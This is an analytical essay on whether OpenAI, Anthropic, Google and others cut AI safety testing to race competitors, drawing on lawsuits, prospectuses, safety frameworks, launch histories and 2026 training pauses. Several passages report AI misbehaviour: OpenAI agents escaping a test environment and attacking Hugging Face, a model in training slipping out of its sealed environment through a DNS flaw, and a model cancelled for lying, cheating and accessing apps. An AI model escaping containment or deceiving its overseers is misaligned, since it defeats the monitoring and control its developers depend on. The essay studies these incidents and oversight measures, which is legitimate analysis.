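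So far this is an accusation by people who are suing Altman, though it would be an admission about both timing and safety if he said it himself. The second complaint adds little support to the first, because lawyers read one another's filings and the same press reports, and both complaints may rely on the same few former employees.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI looked more likely to produce internal messages, because the state had subpoenaed the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, 2026, over an attack in July. OpenAI's experimental agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta later summed up his case as "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

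California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by blaming the attack on an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development first. Its opening paragraphs support this with OpenAI's conduct and cite no internal messages about competitors. This may be because OpenAI, according to Bonta, answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that Bonta accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing his investigation.

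A charge of "growth and speed" is also different from a charge of racing, because a company with no competitors can still want to grow quickly. Bonta reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is a serious admission about safety, but it isn't an admission about racing unless someone connects the failures to a rival.

### Why executives rarely write it down

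These cases have shown executives that their private writing can become public. Al-Dahle's remarks to one researcher became public within 15 months. Brockman wrote his diary for himself, but a jury saw it and another state later used it in a lawsuit. Florida is also trying to hold Altman personally liable, which gives him a reason beyond loyalty to OpenAI to be careful about what he says.

Executives who publicly warn about AI also take a legal risk. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to freeze the development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of breaking a state law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*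 (2026) reports that the nonprofits quote the executives' own warnings of catastrophic harm. No court has ruled on the claims, but a lawyer who reads the complaint could reasonably advise a chief executive to leave such warnings out of a speech.

Promising restraint can also expose companies to lawsuits. In September 2026, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow down, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported. In the same two-month period, plaintiffs also sued these companies for going too fast.

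The risk that an email will be used in court affects what people write. Suppose a manager thinks an email saying "we have to cut the tests because Google launches on Tuesday" would save a day of argument, worth $100,000 to the company. If the email has a 1% chance of reaching a courtroom and would add $50 million to the damages there, its expected cost is $500,000, so the manager does better to make a phone call. The company cuts the tests either way, but an unrecorded call leaves no document to subpoena.

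The same caution applies when lawyers find no admission. Suppose they would find a written admission in 5% of cases where a company had cut its tests to beat a rival, and never where it hadn't. An outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that a company had cut its tests should still put it at about 49% after learning that the lawyers had found nothing.

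## What companies write for investors and into their safety policies

An executive who fears a subpoena can call instead of emailing, but a company that wants to sell shares has to describe its business in writing. Frontier AI companies also publish safety frameworks, policies that specify which safeguards each dangerous ability requires. Lawyers usually review prospectuses and safety frameworks before outsiders see them, so a mention of competitors in either is rarely accidental.

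American law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important, but it is stricter in some settings than in others. A start-up that lies on its slides to venture capitalists commits fraud, though no regulator reviews the slides first. Executives of a public company have some legal protection for predictions they make on an earnings call if they warn that the predictions may be wrong. Alphabet (2024), Google's parent company, therefore opened its call that July with a "Safe Harbor" warning that "actual results could differ materially". The protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. If the prospectus for that sale contains a serious falsehood or omits something important, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

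A company preparing a prospectus therefore has good reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of, since an unnecessary warning does little harm and a missing one can lead to a lawsuit. In a safety framework, the lawyers will want fewer promises and more exceptions, because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its promises and California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. So most warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of what a company expects to happen, while an exception in a safety framework is fairly good evidence that the company can imagine using it.

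### Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck

In the spring of 2023 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* summarizes the company documents, which TechCrunch had obtained. In its slides, Anthropic proposed a model, tentatively called "Claude-Next", that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, and said it would have to spend $1 billion over 18 months to build it. The publication Newcomer, which also obtained the slides, quoted a forecast that within three years Anthropic could provide a "1-1 tutor, coach, or therapist for anyone in the world".

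Anthropic also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The forum thread *Anthropic* reproduces this part of TechCrunch's report.

Here Anthropic admits to rivalry and gives a reason to hurry. A company that believes this claim will expect being first to win it every later market as well as the next one, so a short test will be far more tempting than in the earlier two-company example. Anthropic was asking for money to take on OpenAI, so most investors would have assumed that "anyone" included OpenAI. The word might have meant only newcomers, in which case a company that planned only to keep level with OpenAI could have written the sentence honestly.

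The sentence was also a sales pitch. A start-up that needs billions has a strong incentive to tell investors that they can't wait to see who wins, so the sentence is better evidence of what Anthropic thought would persuade investors than of what its founders privately believed.

### Pichai on the danger of spending too little

Pichai made a milder version of the argument on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held on July 23. He told analysts that the risk of investing too little in AI to be in front was much greater than the risk of investing too much. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Alphabet had spent $13.2 billion on capital investments that quarter, 91% more than a year earlier. The cost of building AI models at Google DeepMind and Google Research had doubled to $2.2 billion. Analysts were watching for signs that such spending was bringing in revenue, as the NZ Herald noted,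 so Pichai needed to justify it.

Zuckerberg used the same reasoning 14 months later when he said Meta would rather waste a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late. Pichai named no competitor either, but being in front means being ahead of someone, so his remark implicitly admits rivalry. That seems at odds with his statements in interviews that he was ignoring the competition. He may have seen no contradiction, because a company can match its rivals' spending without matching their launch dates. Buying more chips doesn't shorten safety tests, and testers can use some of the chips.

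### The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. Analysts had been waiting for it, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* had advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models.

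Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing to threats to its business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second kind of prospectus for AI. The complaint is fair, but the existing kind of prospectus is meant to protect people who buy shares.

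If another company could copy a sentence into its own filing and change only the name, the sentence is probably standard legal wording rather than a specific disclosure. Examples include a warning that competition is intense and most warnings about hackers.

Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It also warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic had refused to agree that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic challenged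 the designation in court, and a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

Anthropic states here that it may lose sales by keeping a safeguard, and the dispute had already begun when it wrote this. But the safeguard limits what customers may do with a model and has little to do with how long anyone tests the model before release. The pressure came from a government, and competitors matter only because a customer who leaves Anthropic will probably buy from one of them.

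### Can safety work keep up?

Anthropic amended the filing a week later. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that in the amendment, the company said it was increasingly using AI to speed up its own research, so its models might improve faster than it could develop, check and introduce safeguards for them. It had previously noticed a large acceleration too late and said this could happen again. It also said it might soon reach what its safety framework defines as dramatic, AI-driven acceleration, although no existing model had reached that point.

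Very few companies could copy that into their own filings. IT之家 notes that sceptics would say a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that announcing a model able to improve itself is good publicity. That suspicion is reasonable for the forecast, but it applies less well to Anthropic's unflattering admission that it had missed an acceleration in its own laboratory.

The passage mentions no competitor. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic told investors in October that competition required it to pursue a kind of progress that it warned in November might outpace its safety work. Together, the two statements come close to an admission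 about safety that neither makes alone. However, the first is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, and the filing's own wording is probably more hedged.

Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't practice pacing on its own, apart from letting evaluators work inside the company. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Nolan, by contrast, calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest that any company has made before going public. They are judging the filing by different standards. Most companies don't tell investors that their technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but "could" is mild compared with Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

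Some of the pressure on Anthropic is visible in its finances, even without any admission. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue, so Anthropic has to grow very quickly. Revenue had risen 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing and linked to a period when Anthropic struggled against OpenAI.

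New shareholders will have little formal power to make Anthropic hurry. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's leaders are therefore legally free to delay a launch and must decide for themselves when a delay is worth the money.

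### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to include a clause about competitors. When it announced the revision, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

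This is an admission about safety, because OpenAI reserves the right to reduce its safeguards in response to a competitor. Nadella, Pichai and Altman said nothing as direct in the interviews described earlier. OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first

1. "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed,
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment,
3. assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and
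4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

OpenAI judges whether the first and third conditions are met. The third is easiest to meet when a competitor has been most careless. If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from another company's model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds less danger than the first did.

The fourth condition sets a minimum that falls with the competitor's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases a model that stops only 60%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 61% and still be more protective than the competitor, but its model would answer 39 times as many dangerous requests as before. Only the third condition could prevent this.

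Still, the clause applies only if a competitor releases a dangerous system with weaker safeguards, and even then OpenAI may leave its own requirements unchanged. A competitor that launches first, or launches a better system, doesn't trigger it.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics picked out this line when the new framework appeared. They also objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI didn't need the competitor clause to make that change. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, so the clause mainly gives outsiders advance notice of what reason OpenAI might cite and what it would check first.

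OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. The *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI relaxed one of those practices because of a competitor, it might break no law, provided it hadn't promised the same thing in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

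### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable.

The company loosened some details over the next two years and gave technical reasons. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, because it thought such insiders added little to the risks in question.

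Anthropic cited competition from other companies as a reason for rewriting its safety policy, a change that took effect on February 24, 2026. Purnell reports in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* that the company had promised in 2023 to delay potentially dangerous AI development, but now said it would not do so if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also said in its announcement that the "policy environment" had shifted.

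Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the explanation that the change is a response to "a collective action problem", in which each party acting alone gets a result that none of them wants. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

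Anthropic therefore divided its old promise in two. One column of a table lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the industry grows with the danger. For models that could help a person with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around reliably, but it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request.

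In the industry column, Anthropic says models that could automate AI research require a strong argument that no customer, thief or malicious employee could use them to cause a catastrophe. That probably means security at roughly level 4 on the RAND research institute's scale, a level meant to stop most attacks by the best state hackers. In its own column, Anthropic lists measures it will take, such as "moonshot" security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development, but doesn't guarantee that they will be enough. Companies rarely publish their view of what safety requires alongside a plan that may fall short of it.

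### Three promises and a gap

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) came with an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The July version of the appendix contains three promises. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. Models meet this definition if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if overall AI progress is at least twice as fast as normal, with two years' progress in one. For example, if models normally grew ninefold a year in effective scale, a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to grow 81-fold in a year to meet the second test.

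| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
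| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | "A significant effort" to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider pausing" | Anthropic decides |

The last row, which isn't in the appendix, describes the situation that the first two promises don't cover. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

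The first promise closely resembles how the leading team behaves in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where that team is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's policy includes a similar rule, but the company may still choose to be careful in a close race.

In the second promise, Anthropic says it will be as careful as its competitors if all of them are careful. Such a promise can solve a stag hunt, but this one requires "strong evidence" about every competitor. If there were four competitors and Anthropic was 90% sure that each was careful, it would be only about 66% sure that all four were, assuming its doubts about them were independent. That may not count as strong evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

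The third promise is a modest version of the race to the top, limited to improvements that would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the competitor.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy requires nothing to happen before a release. "You can just release things," he writes. He also says that Anthropic will try hard to match competitors' strong safety measures but will go ahead even if it fails. That description fits the third promise in the July text, but the second requires Anthropic to delay until it has caught up.

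Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. In April it added that it might pause even when none of the promises applied, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it clarified that the test for accelerating progress isn't met if AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down by the same amount. The first two promises depend on this test, so Anthropic could be getting an enormous amount of help from its own models without either promise taking effect.

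### Has either company used its clause?

If OpenAI relaxed its requirements because of a competitor, it would have to announce that, and there is no known case of it doing so. In August 2026 it was instead slowing the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

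Anthropic writes in the July policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It would also be hard for the company to rely on its competitors' behavior without leaving a record. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in the report and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic may leave some of this out of the published version, but it promises to disclose that it has removed something.

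In its August report, Anthropic described an internal system called Model 2 and said it had no current plans to release the model. Axios reported that employees were already using it heavily for coding and generating data. Keeping a model from customers protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow the race if the model is helping to build its successor. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if the other companies slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally.

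The first two promises may soon be tested. In its November amendment, Anthropic expected that it might shortly reach the threshold for highly capable models. The first promise would then bind it only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor was close. According to IT之家, the company is considering another revision to keep humans in control of frontier development. It said it didn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human supervision, even if that became technically possible. IT之家's account of the pledge mentions no exception for a competitor that does let its AI work alone. If Mowshowitz has read the business plan correctly, such a competitor would make the pledge harder to keep.

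### Can one careful company lower the total risk?

Anthropic argues in its defense that society cares about the total risk, which one company can't control. That is true, but a company that stops still removes its own share of that risk. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 9.6%. If one company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 7.8%, a large improvement for a single decision.

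The defense therefore depends on how the other four respond. They might take over the paused company's customers, speed up and lose the benefit of its safety research. If that raises each one's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total is back at 9.6% and the pause has achieved nothing. If their risk rises by less, the pause still helps. Anthropic describes this mechanism in its policy but doesn't estimate its size. Judging the argument requires that estimate, and Anthropic has a financial interest in a high one.

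The main criticism of such clauses is that they let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Suppose five companies each relax their safeguards, and each adds one percentage point to the total risk. Each can truthfully say that its contribution is small compared with the existing danger. Yet the total has risen by five points, and no company has necessarily broken its policy. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless competitor slows this process but does not stop it. Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total, so the public would at least hear about the problem.

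*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI welcomes the new reports, though they rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

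The argument for honesty is persuasive only if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. Even a promise that a company would probably break can be useful, because breaking it in public is embarrassing and employees can quote it in meetings. Anthropic withdrew the promise before a competitor had forced the choice, so it avoided the embarrassment, and nobody will find out whether it would have kept the promise.

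## What the launches themselves show

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have used its clause about competitors. Launches provide more evidence, because there have been many, and each has a date, a product and usually some faults that users found. Several of the best-known launches from 2022 to 2024 look hurried. In 2026, though, OpenAI twice paused training on its best models and dropped one that it had planned to sell, which suggests that it doesn't care only about winning.

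### ChatGPT's 13 days

In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff that they had two weeks to release a chatbot, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times. The order confused some of them. OpenAI had spent the year working toward GPT-4, which was nearly ready after months of testing. The company planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. But some top executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, so staff updated an unreleased one that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. ChatGPT came out 13 days later.

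This claim comes from anonymous insiders, and OpenAI declined to comment. If an executive had said it on the record, it would be at least as clear an admission about timing as Altman's promise to "pull up some releases" after DeepSeek.

The executives had also only imagined the rival's move. Meta had released two AI systems that year, but one flopped and Meta withdrew the other after three days. No public launch could have prompted OpenAI to release ChatGPT when it did.

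Other accounts give other reasons for ChatGPT's release. According to a Forbes article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that fall to work on more specialized tools, but returned to it in November because those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and products like the image generator Stable Diffusion were attracting attention in the field. OODA Loop reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled the executives spending a whole meeting on whether to release it, with Altman in favor of "just trying it". Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that the company saw ChatGPT as a "research preview", meant partly to find flaws through public feedback.

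More than one of these reasons could be true. The wish for feedback alone could explain the two-week deadline, since OpenAI wanted to use the feedback to improve GPT-4, which was only months away. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the planned period, so fear of rivals doesn't seem to have changed the more powerful model's release date.

OpenAI had longer to test the chatbot than the thirteen days between the order and the launch. It already had a version of the product, and its engineers had known the underlying model for two years. Most of the problems after the launch were ones they could have expected: outages, biased or false answers, and users who found ways around the safety features. Altman called the product "incredibly limited" and warned people not to rely on it for anything important.

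OpenAI had also given ChatGPT more freedom on sensitive subjects than its image generator, DALL-E 2. Khaleej Times reports that some executives, including Altman, had found DALL-E 2's safeguards heavy-handed. So one of ChatGPT's looser safeguards probably came from these executives' preferences and would have existed without a deadline.

### Bing and Bard

Microsoft launched its new Bing on February 7, 2023, a day after Google announced Bard. Three days later, Microsoft's Kevin Scott explained on the *Hard Fork* podcast why his company had been able to move so fast. According to *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023), he partly credited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to take down within a day in 2016 because it copied users' abuse. Tay had pushed the company to build up its safety work. When OpenAI's new model arrived, Scott said, there was less internal resistance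 than one might imagine because staff knew what they had to do to "launch it with confidence", though he expected some mistakes.

In long conversations the new Bing became erratic and sometimes hostile, and within days Microsoft limited how many turns a conversation could have.

A fault can appear after launch even if nobody skimped on testing. If a chatbot misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a team that tries 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, while a million users with one conversation each will see it about 100 times in total. This is a sound version of Nadella's argument that developers have to learn "out in the world".

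It fits Bing only in part. The trouble appeared in long conversations, so testers who held enough of them should have found it. Microsoft had probably tested Bing mostly as a search engine, with short exchanges, and hadn't expected people to chat with it for hours. A turn limit took only days to add, so Microsoft could have launched with one with little delay. This looks more like a failure to think of the right test than a decision to skip it.

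The waiting list is a little harder to defend. Microsoft let people in gradually, which is a sensible precaution with a new product, but it let them in sooner if they installed the Bing app, which had no clear connection to limiting the harm from unknown faults.

Bard made a factual error in its first public showing, and Google then lost $100 billion in market value. This looks like the market force that Askell and colleagues hoped for, in which a company loses money when its product is unreliable. But investors may instead have been reacting to how slow Google had looked that week. A company will test more next time if it believes shareholders punished its error, but less if it believes they punished its lateness, and its managers can't tell from the share price which belief is right. The error was also harmless and easy to spot, whereas a model's ability to help somebody build a weapon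 wouldn't come up in a product demonstration.

*ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, published by The Decoder, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Google's biggest services had only a few months to add generative AI under the code red. "We're throwing spaghetti at the wall," one employee said. A spokesperson replied that Google had mainly encouraged employees to try its AI products internally before a wider release. This is a form of testing, but employees who use a chatbot for their own work will find clumsy answers before dangerous ones.

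Bloomberg's later report on ethical lapses at Google, already cited for the company's changed "appetite for risk", also made the more serious accusation that a manager overruled reviewers whose risk evaluation found Bard wasn't ready for its public launch. The manager replied that senior leaders had considered the reviewers' concerns and approved a limited, experimental launch.

If the report is right, longer testing wouldn't have helped, because the testers had already reached a conclusion. The decision to overrule them shows why the length of a test is a poor measure of safety by itself. It doesn't prove recklessness, since reviewers can be too cautious and somebody has to be able to overrule them.

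After the launch, Pichai spoke openly about Bard's flaws. He said on the television program *60 Minutes* that it invented facts, that this was "expected" and that nobody in the field had solved the problem (Fordyce and Murray, 2023, *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*). Google's remedy was a button that let users check an answer with an ordinary search, which helps careful users but not the less careful ones, who were the main worry.

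A New York Times account of the year, quoted in the blog post *Cage match in valley 2 Google suits up* (2023), concluded that Silicon Valley's leaders had "shunted" safety worries aside for the moment rather than ignored them. That seems fair to Bard but less fair to ChatGPT, for which there is better evidence that the launch date changed than that safety work was skipped.

### What a week of testing would miss

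OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's conference, after what Florida alleges was a single week of testing.

The timing alone proves little, because Google sets the date of its conference well in advance and OpenAI could have picked the day before it without giving up any testing. The allegation that testing lasted only a week matters more. If expert testers have a 20% chance each week of finding a particular serious fault, they have an 80% chance of missing it after one week but only a 17% chance after eight. Extra weeks help most with faults that nobody knows to look for, because people find those by trying things.

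Even if Florida proves that OpenAI rushed the tests, it will still have to link the rushed testing to the harm. GPT-4o's best-known fault, its sycophancy, had become severe by spring 2025, about a year after the launch. Seven more weeks of testing in 2024 would probably not have caught a fault that later training made worse. OpenAI would have needed good tests of each update to catch it, and it was not trying to release those updates before a conference.

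### Faster releases, faster tests

When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up with "this faster cadence". It had therefore built a growing set of automated tests, which experts would supplement with slower "deep dives".

The news article *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributes the revision to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly, and notes that critics had accused OpenAI of lowering its safety standards. OpenAI gave a technical reason for the faster pace and mentioned no rival in explaining the new tests. But it fit the tests to the pace of releases, when it could have released models only as often as the slow tests allowed.

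Whether automated tests amount to a cut in safety testing depends on what they replace. They can put 10,000 questions about dangerous chemicals to a model overnight, which is faster and more thorough than a person working from a list. They are much worse at detecting that a model behaves strangely after two hours of conversation, unless someone has already written a test for that problem.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether testing times have shrunk, because the published figures measure different things.

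| Launch | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 13 days | From the order to staff until the launch |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Months | Testing and adjustment before mid-November 2022 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | Safety testing, as Florida alleges |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Several weeks | Trials by business customers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 27 days | From OpenAI's public warning about hacking abilities until the launch |

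These five launches don't establish a trend, and because all five are OpenAI products, they can't show whether Google or Anthropic tests for longer. A fair comparison would require each company to publish the same three dates for every model: when it stopped changing the final version, when testers first got that version, and when the public did. Companies could add these dates to their system cards in a single line.

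### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI warned that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its tests and slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI was following its own rule. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company promises not to release models that reach the "High" level of danger until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" models, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release them. The rule makes sense because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous to the company training it.

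Eleven days later, OpenAI gave details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring the models would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

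OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Smaller training runs continued during the pause, as did other research and work on products for customers.

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company released the model two days later, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

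Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long Astra waited, because the company hadn't announced a launch date. The safeguards delayed it by about three weeks if OpenAI had meant to launch in mid-August, but caused no delay that a customer would notice if it had always meant to launch in early September. Altman's remark about DeepSeek is hard to check for the same reason. It would be unfair to demand the original date when a company claims to have hurried but not when it claims to have slowed down.

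The pause in training is better evidence than the delay, because OpenAI left expensive work undone for two weeks while its competitors carried on. Anthropic saw no reason to join in, saying its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article added that neither company was stopping.

In the simplest prisoner's dilemma no company pauses alone, so OpenAI's payoffs must have been different. The obvious reason is that it had just had an accident of its own, the attack on Hugging Face in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that, according to Altman, the breach had forced the company to pause training. In the earlier two-company example, each company tests too little because half the harm from an accident falls on its rival. When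 a model attacks the systems of the company training it, far more of the harm falls on that company, so caution is also in its own interest.

That makes the pause less of a sacrifice but more reassuring, because a company that slows down to protect itself will probably do so again. It will slow down only for dangers that threaten it, though, and those don't include a model giving bad medical advice to strangers.

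OpenAI has since said that pausing hurt its competitive position, according to a summary of a company post in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company says it kept the safeguard and lost ground, which is the opposite of admitting that it gave up safety to compete. It has an interest in saying so, because the same post asks for rules that would make other companies do the same.

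### A second pause and a canceled model

The next interruption came on September 20, when a model that OpenAI was training to use search sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. The training environment was supposed to be sealed off. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, that a person began investigating three minutes later, and that the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

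In August, OpenAI had said that staff who received a highest-priority alert should pause the activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Two and a half hours is much longer, though the staff may have had reasons, or the alert may have had a lower priority at first. Still, the monitoring worked and the company published the times, which nobody could have said of a chatbot launch in 2023. OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

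The company kept selling new products during this pause. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that it released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the incident, and describes the pace of its releases as "breakneck". A company finishes training a model well before it sells it, so a pause in training in September affects launches in later months, if at all. Anyone who judged OpenAI's caution by its launch dates would have concluded that it was recklessly hasty in September 2026, even though it wasn't training its best models for a third of that month.

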